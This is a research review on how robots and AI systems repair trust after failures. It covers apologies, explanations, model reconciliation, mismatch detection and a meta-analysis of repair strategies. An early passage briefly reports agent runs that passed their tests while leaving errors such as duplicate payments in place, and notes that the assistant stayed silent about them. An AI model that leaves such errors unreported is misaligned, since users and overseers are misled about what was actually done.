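Some of the robot findings probably also apply to text-based chatbots. People lose trust after a failure and regain part of it when the system next succeeds. Explanations help when they tell people what to expect, and a specific remedy helps more than a general promise. Refunds and vouchers should work as well from a chatbot as from a delivery robot, although neither of the two chatbot trust experiments tested compensation.

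Other findings depend on a body or a shared space. A chatbot can't cross a line of tape on the floor, and the advice to delay an apology until the next decision came mainly from studies of people looking for a way out of a fire. Results from humanoid robots may not hold for a plain chat window, since a human-like picture alone changed who could safely take the blame in the fish oil study. Whether someone can undo the damage matters more than whether the loss is physical. A developer may be no more able to recover deleted work than a robot's partner is to mend a broken cup.

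Perhaps the biggest difference between robots and AI assistants is that a robot's partner can often see the failure. When an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system returns a message that the action succeeded. In one set of tasks in *SecondChance*, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, including duplicate payments. Silence did better than most messages in Nagy's coin game, but players there could see what the robot had done. If an assistant stays silent about a duplicate payment, its user may have no reason to look for one.

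## Tests of systems that diagnose and correct a mismatch

A robot or AI assistant has to notice an error, such as a duplicate payment, before it can tell the user about it. Most robot experiments skip this step because the researchers plan the failure and write the apology in advance. Harland and colleagues note in their review that an apologising system must identify when to apologise, work out what happened so that it can explain it, and change its behaviour. They found few attempts to build such a system.

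Deciding who should fix the problem and checking the result also matter in practice. The warehouse robot, for example, misread "the next box" and followed the order of the pile instead of the order sheet.

1. Notice that something is wrong. The robot registers that the worker has pushed the box away. Otherwise it keeps bringing boxes from the pile.
2. Find the cause. The camera read the serial number correctly, so the problem is how the robot interpreted "next". Without this step, it might recalibrate its camera and apologise for a misreading that never happened.
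3. Decide who should fix it. Only the worker knows which order they meant, but the robot can fetch the box. If the robot guesses alone, it may replace one wrong interpretation with another.
4. Change the plan or the goal. The robot starts working from the order sheet. If it only swaps this one box, the mistake will return with the next request.
5. Check the result. The robot compares the new box with the sheet. Otherwise it may announce a repair that failed.

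A diagnosis with a repair plan can help much more than a notice that an error has occurred. In *SecondChance*, the notice alone did not help the best model, but the diagnosis and plan did.

### Explanation as a change to the person's model

Sometimes the robot is right and the person only lacks a fact. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this will wonder why it does so before carrying a block somewhere.

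Their method describes a task as a model that contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. The cost of a plan is the total cost of its actions, or infinity if the plan doesn't reach the goal. Call the robot's model *R*, the person's idea of that model *H*, and the cost of the cheapest plan in each best(*R*) and best(*H*). A plan needs explaining when it is the cheapest in the robot's model but not in the person's:

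cost(plan, *R*) = best(*R*), but cost(plan, *H*) > best(*H*)

An explanation is a set of changes to *H*, each of which makes it agree with *R* on one more point. The changes produce an updated model *H*′, in which the robot's plan must be closer to the cheapest one than it was before:

cost(plan, *H*′) − best(*H*′) < cost(plan, *H*) − best(*H*)

If the left side is zero, the explanation is complete, because the person can no longer think of a better plan. To find the shortest complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and searches through possible changes to it.

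Suppose Fetch plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down, which takes four actions. The person thinks it could skip the tucking and take only three. Fetch's model and the person's differ on three points: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling the person the first point is enough, because the shorter plan then fails in their model too.

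However, the shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the robot. If they later learn that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. Including the third point from the start prevents this. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls an explanation monotonic if nothing else the person learns about the robot's model can make the plan look invalid or wasteful.

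This definition works better when the person lacks information than when they disagree with the robot. The goal is part of the model, so a robot could explain a plan by telling the person that it has a different goal. The plan would then make sense given that goal, which would solve the formal problem, but the person might still object. For example, the minefield guide's explanation made its choice of route understandable but also made people think the guide was less benevolent.

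A follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the method with people. In the first experiment, 22 participants marked changes on a teammate's outdated map to justify a robot's route to them. Most marked every change, but when the instructions asked for as little information as possible, most gave the shortest complete explanation.

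Another 27 people then played a rescue commander who had to judge whether a robot's route was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Players who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, and most players strongly agreed that their trust had increased. That increase was reasonable because every route in the game was passable, but this also means the study can't show whether people would notice an impassable route if the robot explained it persuasively.

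A robot can also try to avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects. In the rescue game, routes that did this had an average cost of 16. The robot's best routes averaged 5.5 but took 2.5 map changes to explain, and compromise routes averaged 8.5 and took one change. These averages come from partly different maps, but they suggest that conforming to a mistaken expectation can raise a route's cost considerably. Even when the robot conformed, players still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

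### When the person has to correct the robot

In other cases, the robot's model is wrong. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, which offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. If it doesn't offer an action, the user can ask why. A language model picks out the action and the object from the question, then goes through the robot's records in a fixed order:

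1. Does the robot's database contain this kind of object? If not, the robot explains that it doesn't know the object.
2. Is the action already available? If so, there is no real disagreement, and the robot says that it can do it.
3. Has the robot located such an object nearby? If not, it says so.
4. Is an unmet condition blocking the action? If so, the robot names the condition. If not, it explains that nobody has trained it to perform that action.

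Chakraborti and colleagues' method assumes that the robot knows the person's model. This system doesn't need that knowledge, because the user's question reveals where the two models differ.

In the worked example, the user asks why the robot can't grasp a "greenish cup". The language model matches this to "green_mug" in the database, but the robot has not located a green mug, so it says that it can't see one. The user can accept this or reply that the mug is there. If the user says it is there, a model that interprets images searches the camera picture for the mug and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the system adds the mug to the robot's records and asks the user to steer the gripper towards it to supply its position.

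Disagreements about the state of an object are simpler. If the robot has recorded a microwave as closed and the user says it is open, the system overwrites the record. But the user can't teach the robot a new kind of object or a new skill this way. Adding those often takes an expert.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79 percent of the unmet conditions, and 78 percent of its recovery suggestions were correct. Some errors came from labels in the robot's database. For example, the language model sometimes interpreted "ikea_bagganas", the product name used for a kitchen cabinet, as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the score for unmet conditions from 79 to 92 percent. A model that saw the camera picture but not the robot's records did worse on all three tests.

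These figures measure correct replies, not completed tasks. In a demonstration on the real robot, the experimenters corrected its records. The robot then offered two grasps it had previously withheld and completed both with the experimenters' help. This shows that the whole process can work, but not how often it does.

The system's weak point is that it accepts what the user says even when the camera finds no sign of the object. A user who wrongly insists that the microwave is open could send the arm into a closed door. The user is steering the arm and can stop it, but a more independent robot should check again before it acts.

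A robot and a person may also each know something the other doesn't. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-way exchange for this case. It starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot did not predict. A language model then identifies who lacks which fact. If the person lacks one, the robot supplies it and asks them to restate it to check that they have understood. The exchange ends once each can predict the other's plan to within a set tolerance. The paper describes an experiment about hosting a dinner party but reports no results.

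A person and a robot can predict each other's actions without agreeing on them. For example, a worker may know exactly which shortcut a robot will take and still not want the robot to take it. Besch and colleagues leave mismatched goals to future work.

### An agent that changes its priorities

In 2023, Harland and colleagues addressed conflicting priorities with a simulated agent that apologises and changes its priorities. The agent moves around a living room on a grid. Its main task is to collect rubbish and return home, which earns 50 points minus 1 for each step. It loses 50 points on a separate scale if it leaves a table out of place, and 50 on another if it runs over a cat's tail. In both layouts they tested, the agent cannot finish the task without incurring one of these penalties.

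Each objective *i* has a threshold *T*ᵢ, and each action has a value *U*ᵢ for that objective. The agent compares actions by min(*U*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ), first for the main task, then for the table, then for the cat, moving to the next objective only to break a tie. If all three are tied, it compares the full values in the same order. An objective therefore counts only up to its threshold, and setting the threshold to the lowest possible value switches the objective off.

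In one layout, the short route spares the table but not the cat, and scores (47, 0, −50) for the task, table and cat. The long route, which spares only the cat, scores (35, −50, 0). Thresholds of (35, 0, −50) cap these scores, so the short route counts as (35, 0, −50) and the long one as (35, −50, −50). The agent therefore takes the short route and runs over the cat's tail.

If the user becomes upset, the agent looks for an objective that went wrong at that moment and takes the blame. It raises that objective's threshold to the maximum and keeps the priority of anything it has apologised for before. Judging by the agent's later behaviour, the other thresholds, including the one for the main task, fall to their minimum. The new thresholds are therefore (−1000, −50, 0), and the routes count as (−1000, −50, −50) and (−1000, −50, 0), so the agent chooses the long route. It also gives a template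 apology that names the harm and the change. If it has already prioritised that objective, it says it can't improve further.

Harland and colleagues ran ten trials for each kind of simulated user, with ten rounds before the apologies, ten in which the agent could apologise and ten afterwards. The table shows the results when the agent started with all three objectives switched on. Changes are in percentage points, from the ten rounds before the apologies to the ten after.

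| Harm on the short route | What the user minds | Apologies in 100 rounds | Task completed | Table in place | Cat undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Table | 37 | −70 | +70 | +10 |
| Table | Cat | 31 | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| Table | Both | 37 | −70 | +80 | +10 |
| Cat | Table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | Cat | 10 | −10 | −100 | +100 |
| Cat | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method worked in the fifth row. The agent apologised an average of once per trial, and afterwards it always spared the cat and usually still collected the rubbish. It moved the table instead, which this user didn't mind.

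In the first row, the agent protected the table largely by no longer completing its task. It had never learned an efficient route around the table, so its best alternative was to wander or repeat a useless action until time ran out. Harland and colleagues consider this desirable where a mistake would do serious harm. When the only harm is a displaced table, most users would probably prefer to have the rubbish collected.

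In the last row, the agent ran over the cat's tail and apologised in every round. Its accuracy in apologising was 99 percent, but its behaviour did not change. Finding the cause did not help because the agent had learned no way to satisfy both of the user's wishes. In the second row, the diagnosis itself was poor, with an accuracy of 29 percent.

The simulated user also made the first step easy, because it became upset only about harms it minded and the agent always detected this. Real people frown for many reasons, so a robot that used this rule might apologise when the person was upset about something else, such as a stubbed toe. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) lists the agent among several learning methods that adapt to each user's values instead of using one fixed compromise.

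### Checking a request before acting on it

Harland and colleagues' agent learns what someone minds only after upsetting them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, try to detect the mismatch before the robot acts. A world-state mismatch (WSM) occurs when a request depends on something the person takes for granted but the robot cannot confirm. For example, someone who says "I'm thirsty. Pass me the water" assumes that the cup contains water. The robot lifts the opaque cup, finds it too light, says there isn't enough water left and asks whether to add some or bring another drink.

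The system takes in the request and any cues from the person, such as hesitation. It compares these with the robot's sensor readings, information from connected devices and the rules that apply in that place. In the formal version, it calculates a mismatch score:

Δ = λₚΔₚ + λ_dΔ_d + λₙΔₙ + λᵢΔᵢ

The four Δ terms on the right measure disagreement about physical facts, facts from connected devices, norms and the person's intention. The λ terms are weights. The robot stops to deal with the mismatch if the score exceeds a threshold τ, or if the request would break a safety rule or a norm. Zhang and colleagues leave calibrating the threshold to future work.

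A language model does much of the diagnosis, in two stages. It first lists the request's assumptions, the possible kinds of mismatch and the evidence that would confirm or rule out each one. After the robot gathers that evidence, the model discards any mismatch that the evidence doesn't support. If several remain, it gives priority to safety, then norms, agreement between users and efficiency.

The robot's repair depends on the type of mismatch. If a step is missing, the robot inserts it. If a toy is too big for a cup, the robot asks where else to put the toy. If someone wants to put out an electrical fire with water, the robot refuses and suggests something safer. It asks permission before entering a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign, and it tries to negotiate when a parent wants the television off and a child wants it on.

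Zhang and colleagues tried ten such cases five times each, with small variations. Three people with backgrounds in robotics or human-robot interaction decided on the right response without seeing the system's output. The table shows how often the full system and five simpler versions agreed with them.

| Version | Type of mismatch | Evidence needed | Whether to step in before acting | Choice of repair |
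|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only after a visible failure | 28% | – | 10% | 32% |
| Language model alone | 46% | – | 42% | 44% |
| Checks only whether the action is possible | 54% | 48% | 48% | 52% |
| Asks for evidence but never revises its first guess | 64% | 68% | 60% | 62% |
| No information from connected devices | 74% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Full system | 88% | 86% | 86% | 84% |

This is the most direct test of what happens when a step is missing. Without revision in light of evidence, the system identified the right type of mismatch 24 percentage points less often, and its accuracy in choosing a repair fell by almost as much. When the researchers removed information about relative size, the system missed the oversized toy in all five attempts.

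In a separate test that used only text prompts, the language model identified 58 of 60 mismatches when the prompt included information from connected devices and 10 of 60 when it did not. This difference is less impressive than it looks because the device information often gave the answer, for instance that the light was already off. The test shows that a system can't diagnose a mismatch it has no evidence for, but it doesn't show that real household devices would supply that evidence reliably.

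The main test also gives little evidence about false alarms, because most of the cases were built around a mismatch. A system that interrupted every request would have scored well on stepping in, even though users would find it intolerable. The tested system did worst when two people disagreed, giving the expected response in only six of ten attempts.

Checking the result gets the least attention, as with the wheelchair robot. The published procedure records a success once the robot has completed every step of its plan, whether or not the person got what they wanted.

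### Correction compared with words

The next table shows what each team measured.

| Test | Who took part | Task success | Time | User effort | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue maps (Chakraborti and colleagues) | 49 people, with a simulated robot | Correct judgements of routes | No | Requests for explanations | Self-report at the end |
| Wheelchair robot (Besch and colleagues) | The experimenters | Two grasps shown, but no success rate | No | No | No |
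| Living room (Harland and colleagues) | A simulated user | Yes | Only as a penalty for each step | No | No |
| WSM-Aware HRI (Zhang and colleagues) | Three annotators, but no end users | Correct decisions | No | No | No |

None of these tests compared correcting a mismatch with only apologising for it or explaining it. The living-room simulation couldn't make this comparison, because its user reacted to the table and the cat but not to anything the agent said. The experiments with real people came closer, but *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* combined correction with words, and Lane and colleagues compared correction with waiting or doing nothing.

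In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) had 41 participants in a laboratory and a hospital look for medical supplies with the help of a robotic crash cart, while a hidden operator made the cart fail. Asked how the robot should recover, participants strongly preferred speech alone to non-verbal signals or a combination of the two. As failures accumulated, they became less confused but more frustrated. Their preferences don't show which kind of repair works better, because someone searching for supplies in an emergency may like a spoken response and still lose time.

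Researchers could use the wheelchair robot to compare correcting an error with apologising for and explaining it. Suppose the robot's records wrongly show a microwave as closed, and a user who wants to heat a mug of soup points this out. Each user would get one of four responses: a silent update to the record, an apology and explanation without the update, all three, or none of them. Researchers could record whether the soup gets heated, how long it takes, how often the user has to speak up and how much they trust the robot afterwards. Repeating the request the next day would show whether the correction lasted. In some trials, the user should be wrong about the door, because a robot that accepts every correction would otherwise appear to perform well.

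## Reviews and the pooled estimate

The microwave experiment would include a group of users who get no repair, which many studies lack. *Repairing Trust in Robots?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, includes only studies with such a group. It pools the results of 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total.

On average, offering a repair did better than offering none. Esterwood told Hindi, who reported the study for the University of Michigan, that the effect was statistically significant but "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations were the most effective strategies.

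### How small is small?

Experiments measure trust on different scales, so meta-analyses usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the common convention that an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Another way to express the effect is the chance that a randomly chosen person who received a repair reports more trust than a randomly chosen person who did not. If repair made no difference, that chance would be 50 percent. The table shows how it rises with the size of the effect, assuming that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. The last column gives the number of people an experiment needs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

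| Effect in standard deviations | Chance that the person given a repair reports more trust | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 1,571 |
| 0.2 (small) | 56% | 394 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 64% | 64 |
| 0.8 (large) | 71% | 26 |

If the pooled effect is small in Cohen's sense, a randomly chosen person given a repair would report more trust than a randomly chosen person given none about 56 percent of the time. If 50 in 100 people reach a certain level of trust without a repair, about 58 in 100 would reach it with one.

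An effect this small can still be statistically significant, because significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. If all 3,763 participants had taken part in one experiment, split evenly between repair and no repair, an effect of about 0.06 would have been significant. An effect of that size would raise the chance in the table from 50 to only 52 percent.

A failure usually lowers trust by much more than a repair restores on average. In the drone study by Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, civilians' trust fell by 1.72 points on a six-point scale after the missed warning. If the standard deviation of such ratings is about one point, a small repair effect would amount to 0.2 points. When the drone apologized, people regained 0.46 points more than when it said nothing. Results from single experiments can easily be well above or below the average.

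Esterwood's judgement therefore seems right for a designer who hopes a message will undo the damage, but it less clearly justifies saying nothing. An honest sentence takes little effort, so even a small benefit may be worth having, and telling a partner about an error can help the joint work whatever its effect on trust.

The small effect is the difference in trust between people who received a repair and people who did not. Trust can recover considerably in both groups, so a small effect does not mean that people stay distrustful.

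### Why earlier studies disagreed

Three years before the meta-analysis, Esterwood and Robert reviewed the same field without pooling the numbers. Their search returned 566 results, from which they kept only studies that used physical robots and reported the effect of at least one repair. The review and the meta-analysis each included 22 studies, but the two sets differ in design because only the meta-analysis required a no-repair condition.

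The review sorted the findings on trust by strategy:

| Response | Studies where it repaired trust | Studies where it did not | Studies where it damaged trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Other studies found, or tested for, effects that depended on timing or on the severity or type of failure. Counts like these can easily change. In *Having the Right Attitude*, published the same year, Esterwood and Robert counted three studies in which apology did not repair trust, rather than two.

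Explanation failed in five of six studies, yet three years later it came out as one of the two best strategies. Newer studies and the stricter rule for including studies may account for some of the change. But counting successes and failures can also mislead when experiments are small. Suppose five experiments each compare 20 people who got an explanation with 20 who got silence, and each finds a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. None is significant (p is about .35 each time), so a reviewer counts five failures. When the data from all 200 people are pooled, the same benefit is significant (p is about .035).

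Groups of 20 are common in this field, and an experiment with groups of that size has only about a 9 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The studies in the meta-analysis averaged 171 participants, which is a respectable number, but researchers often divide them among four or five conditions, so each group is small. Experiments like these would be likely to produce conflicting results even if every message had the same small effect everywhere.

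Repair probably does not have the same effect in every situation. Esterwood and Robert note in their review that only one study had examined the severity of the failure, and it found explanations less effective after worse failures. If the messages that seemed ineffective followed more serious failures, researchers comparing messages may partly be measuring the effects of the failures.

Another example is denial, which worked in a study that described the events in audio recordings but not in one that showed them on video. Esterwood and Robert suggest that the audio left more room for doubt, which fits Kim and colleagues' theory. But with only one study of each kind, many other differences between them could explain the result just as well.

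People may also process the same message differently. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) draws on individual differences and on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. In that theory, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others go by cues such as the speaker's manner. A worker with time to think might therefore dismiss an apology that gives no reason, while a busy colleague accepts it because it sounds polite.

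The review is a poor guide on timing. Esterwood and Robert write that promises work better soon after a failure than after a delay, and cite Robinette and colleagues' evacuation experiment. But in that experiment, promises worked better when the robot waited until the emergency to make them.

### Where compensation went

Apology and explanation did best in the pooled estimate, but *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* reports that compensation is the most effective strategy. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

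Compensation has had little chance to come out best in a pooled comparison. The 2022 review found 12 studies of apology, five each of explanation and denial, three of promises and only one of compensation, which involved a robot that fetched snacks. Unless researchers tested compensation far more often in the next three years, the meta-analysis published in March 2025 included little or no evidence about it. The article on Nagy's experiment came out after the meta-analysis, in October 2025.

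The review may also have missed studies of service robots, because it searched titles and abstracts for "trust" or "trustworthiness" together with "repair" or "recovery". Research on refunds and vouchers often measures satisfaction or the intention to return, so the word "trust" might never appear.

The comparisons also differ. The pooled estimate compares each strategy with no repair, whereas in Nagy's experiment compensation did significantly better than apology and explanation, but not significantly better than no repair. A strategy can do better than a weak alternative and still be little better than no repair.

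Research outside robotics gives some support to the high ranking of apology and explanation. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, studied a conversational agent that either misunderstood the user or failed to understand at all. The agent then apologised, explained the specific error, offered alternative options or asked the user questions. Every repair except asking questions raised trust significantly compared with no repair. Overall, the human-like apology did no better or worse than the more technical messages. Repairs the agent made alone worked better than those that needed the user's help.

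After a real misunderstanding, though, the user may be the only one who knows what they meant, so the repair with the higher trust rating could leave the agent working on the wrong request.

### One word for several messages

A pooled estimate for "apology" is hard to interpret if studies define apology differently. Harland and colleagues note that even research on apologies between people has no agreed definition. Some scholars define an apology by its parts, such as regret and an offer of repair, while others stress the setting, including who is apologising, to whom and for what. Their review of work on AI apologies, mostly from 2020 to 2023, found discrepancies in how researchers described and measured the features of an apology, and little basis for comparing the studies' approaches.

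Esterwood and Robert's review lists the robot's apology in Sebo and colleagues' experiment as "apology and promise", although it also contained an explanation. Seven of the 22 studies in the 2022 review combined strategies, so a reviewer has to decide which category to count each result under.

Accounts differ on when this research began. *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of how researchers measure and repair trust, dates the first discussion of "trust repair" in robotics to 2015. Harland and colleagues trace research on robot apologies to a 2010 study by Lee and colleagues, who called their messages recovery strategies.

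The outcome measures also vary. Harland and colleagues observe that researchers use "trust" broadly, sometimes to mean people's reliance on a system. A study can therefore count as evidence about trust whether its participants rated a robot as honest or followed it down a corridor.

Harland and colleagues propose describing every apology by five elements: the offender, the offence, the recipient, the interaction between them and the outcome. This would help make new experiments comparable, though not old ones. If researchers reported the full message, the severity of the failure, whether the robot failed again and which outcome they measured, a later meta-analysis could test which of these changes the effect.

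### Questions that an average cannot answer

An average can hide that a message affects only one part of trustworthiness. Harland and colleagues cite early research in which an apology restored a robot's likeability well but its perceived intelligence only partly.

The average can also hide opposite effects on different people or from different robots. Esterwood reports that in the first warehouse experiment, which was small, people saw a human-like robot that made promises as less benevolent than a machine-like one that made the same promises. If a promise raised trust in one kind of robot by 0.5 standard deviations and lowered it in another by 0.1, the average would be an increase of 0.2. In *Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, Esterwood writes that the first aim of this research is to find the strategies most likely to work for a specific user in a specific context, and an overall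 average cannot identify those.

Ratings and behaviour raise a similar problem, since they gave different results in the game that Sebo and colleagues used, and merging them would hide such a difference. Analysing them separately requires enough studies that record comparable behaviour, and retaliating against a robot is not comparable to following one in a fire.

Combined messages need their own experiments. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes an apology with an explanation as among the most effective repairs in earlier work, but this doesn't follow from the pooled ranking, because two messages that each help a little may not help twice as much together. If the explanation reveals a permanent fault, it could cancel the benefit of the apology. An experiment can test this by giving comparable people an apology, an explanation, both or neither after the same failure. Kox, Kerstholt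 and colleagues did this, but with only 66 people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes nearly 800, even in the simpler comparison between one message and silence.

Most of the experiments also end within an hour or so. Adding more of them makes the estimate for that first hour more precise but gives no information about the third month of working with the same robot. By then, people will have seen hundreds of successes and failures, and the first apology may hardly matter. For this reason, Naderi and colleagues call for longer trials on working construction sites.

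They also recommend pairing expressions of regret with corrective action. For the brick-counting task, they suggest that the robot state how confident it is in its count and show a photograph of the storage area, so that the person can count the bricks and know whether to accept the new number.

Experiments rarely test a message like that. Researchers usually script the failures, so the robot performs no better after promising to improve than after staying silent. This may be one reason the effect is so small. A robot that said "I've recalibrated my camera" and then stopped making mistakes might regain far more trust, though most of the gain could come from its better performance rather than the message.
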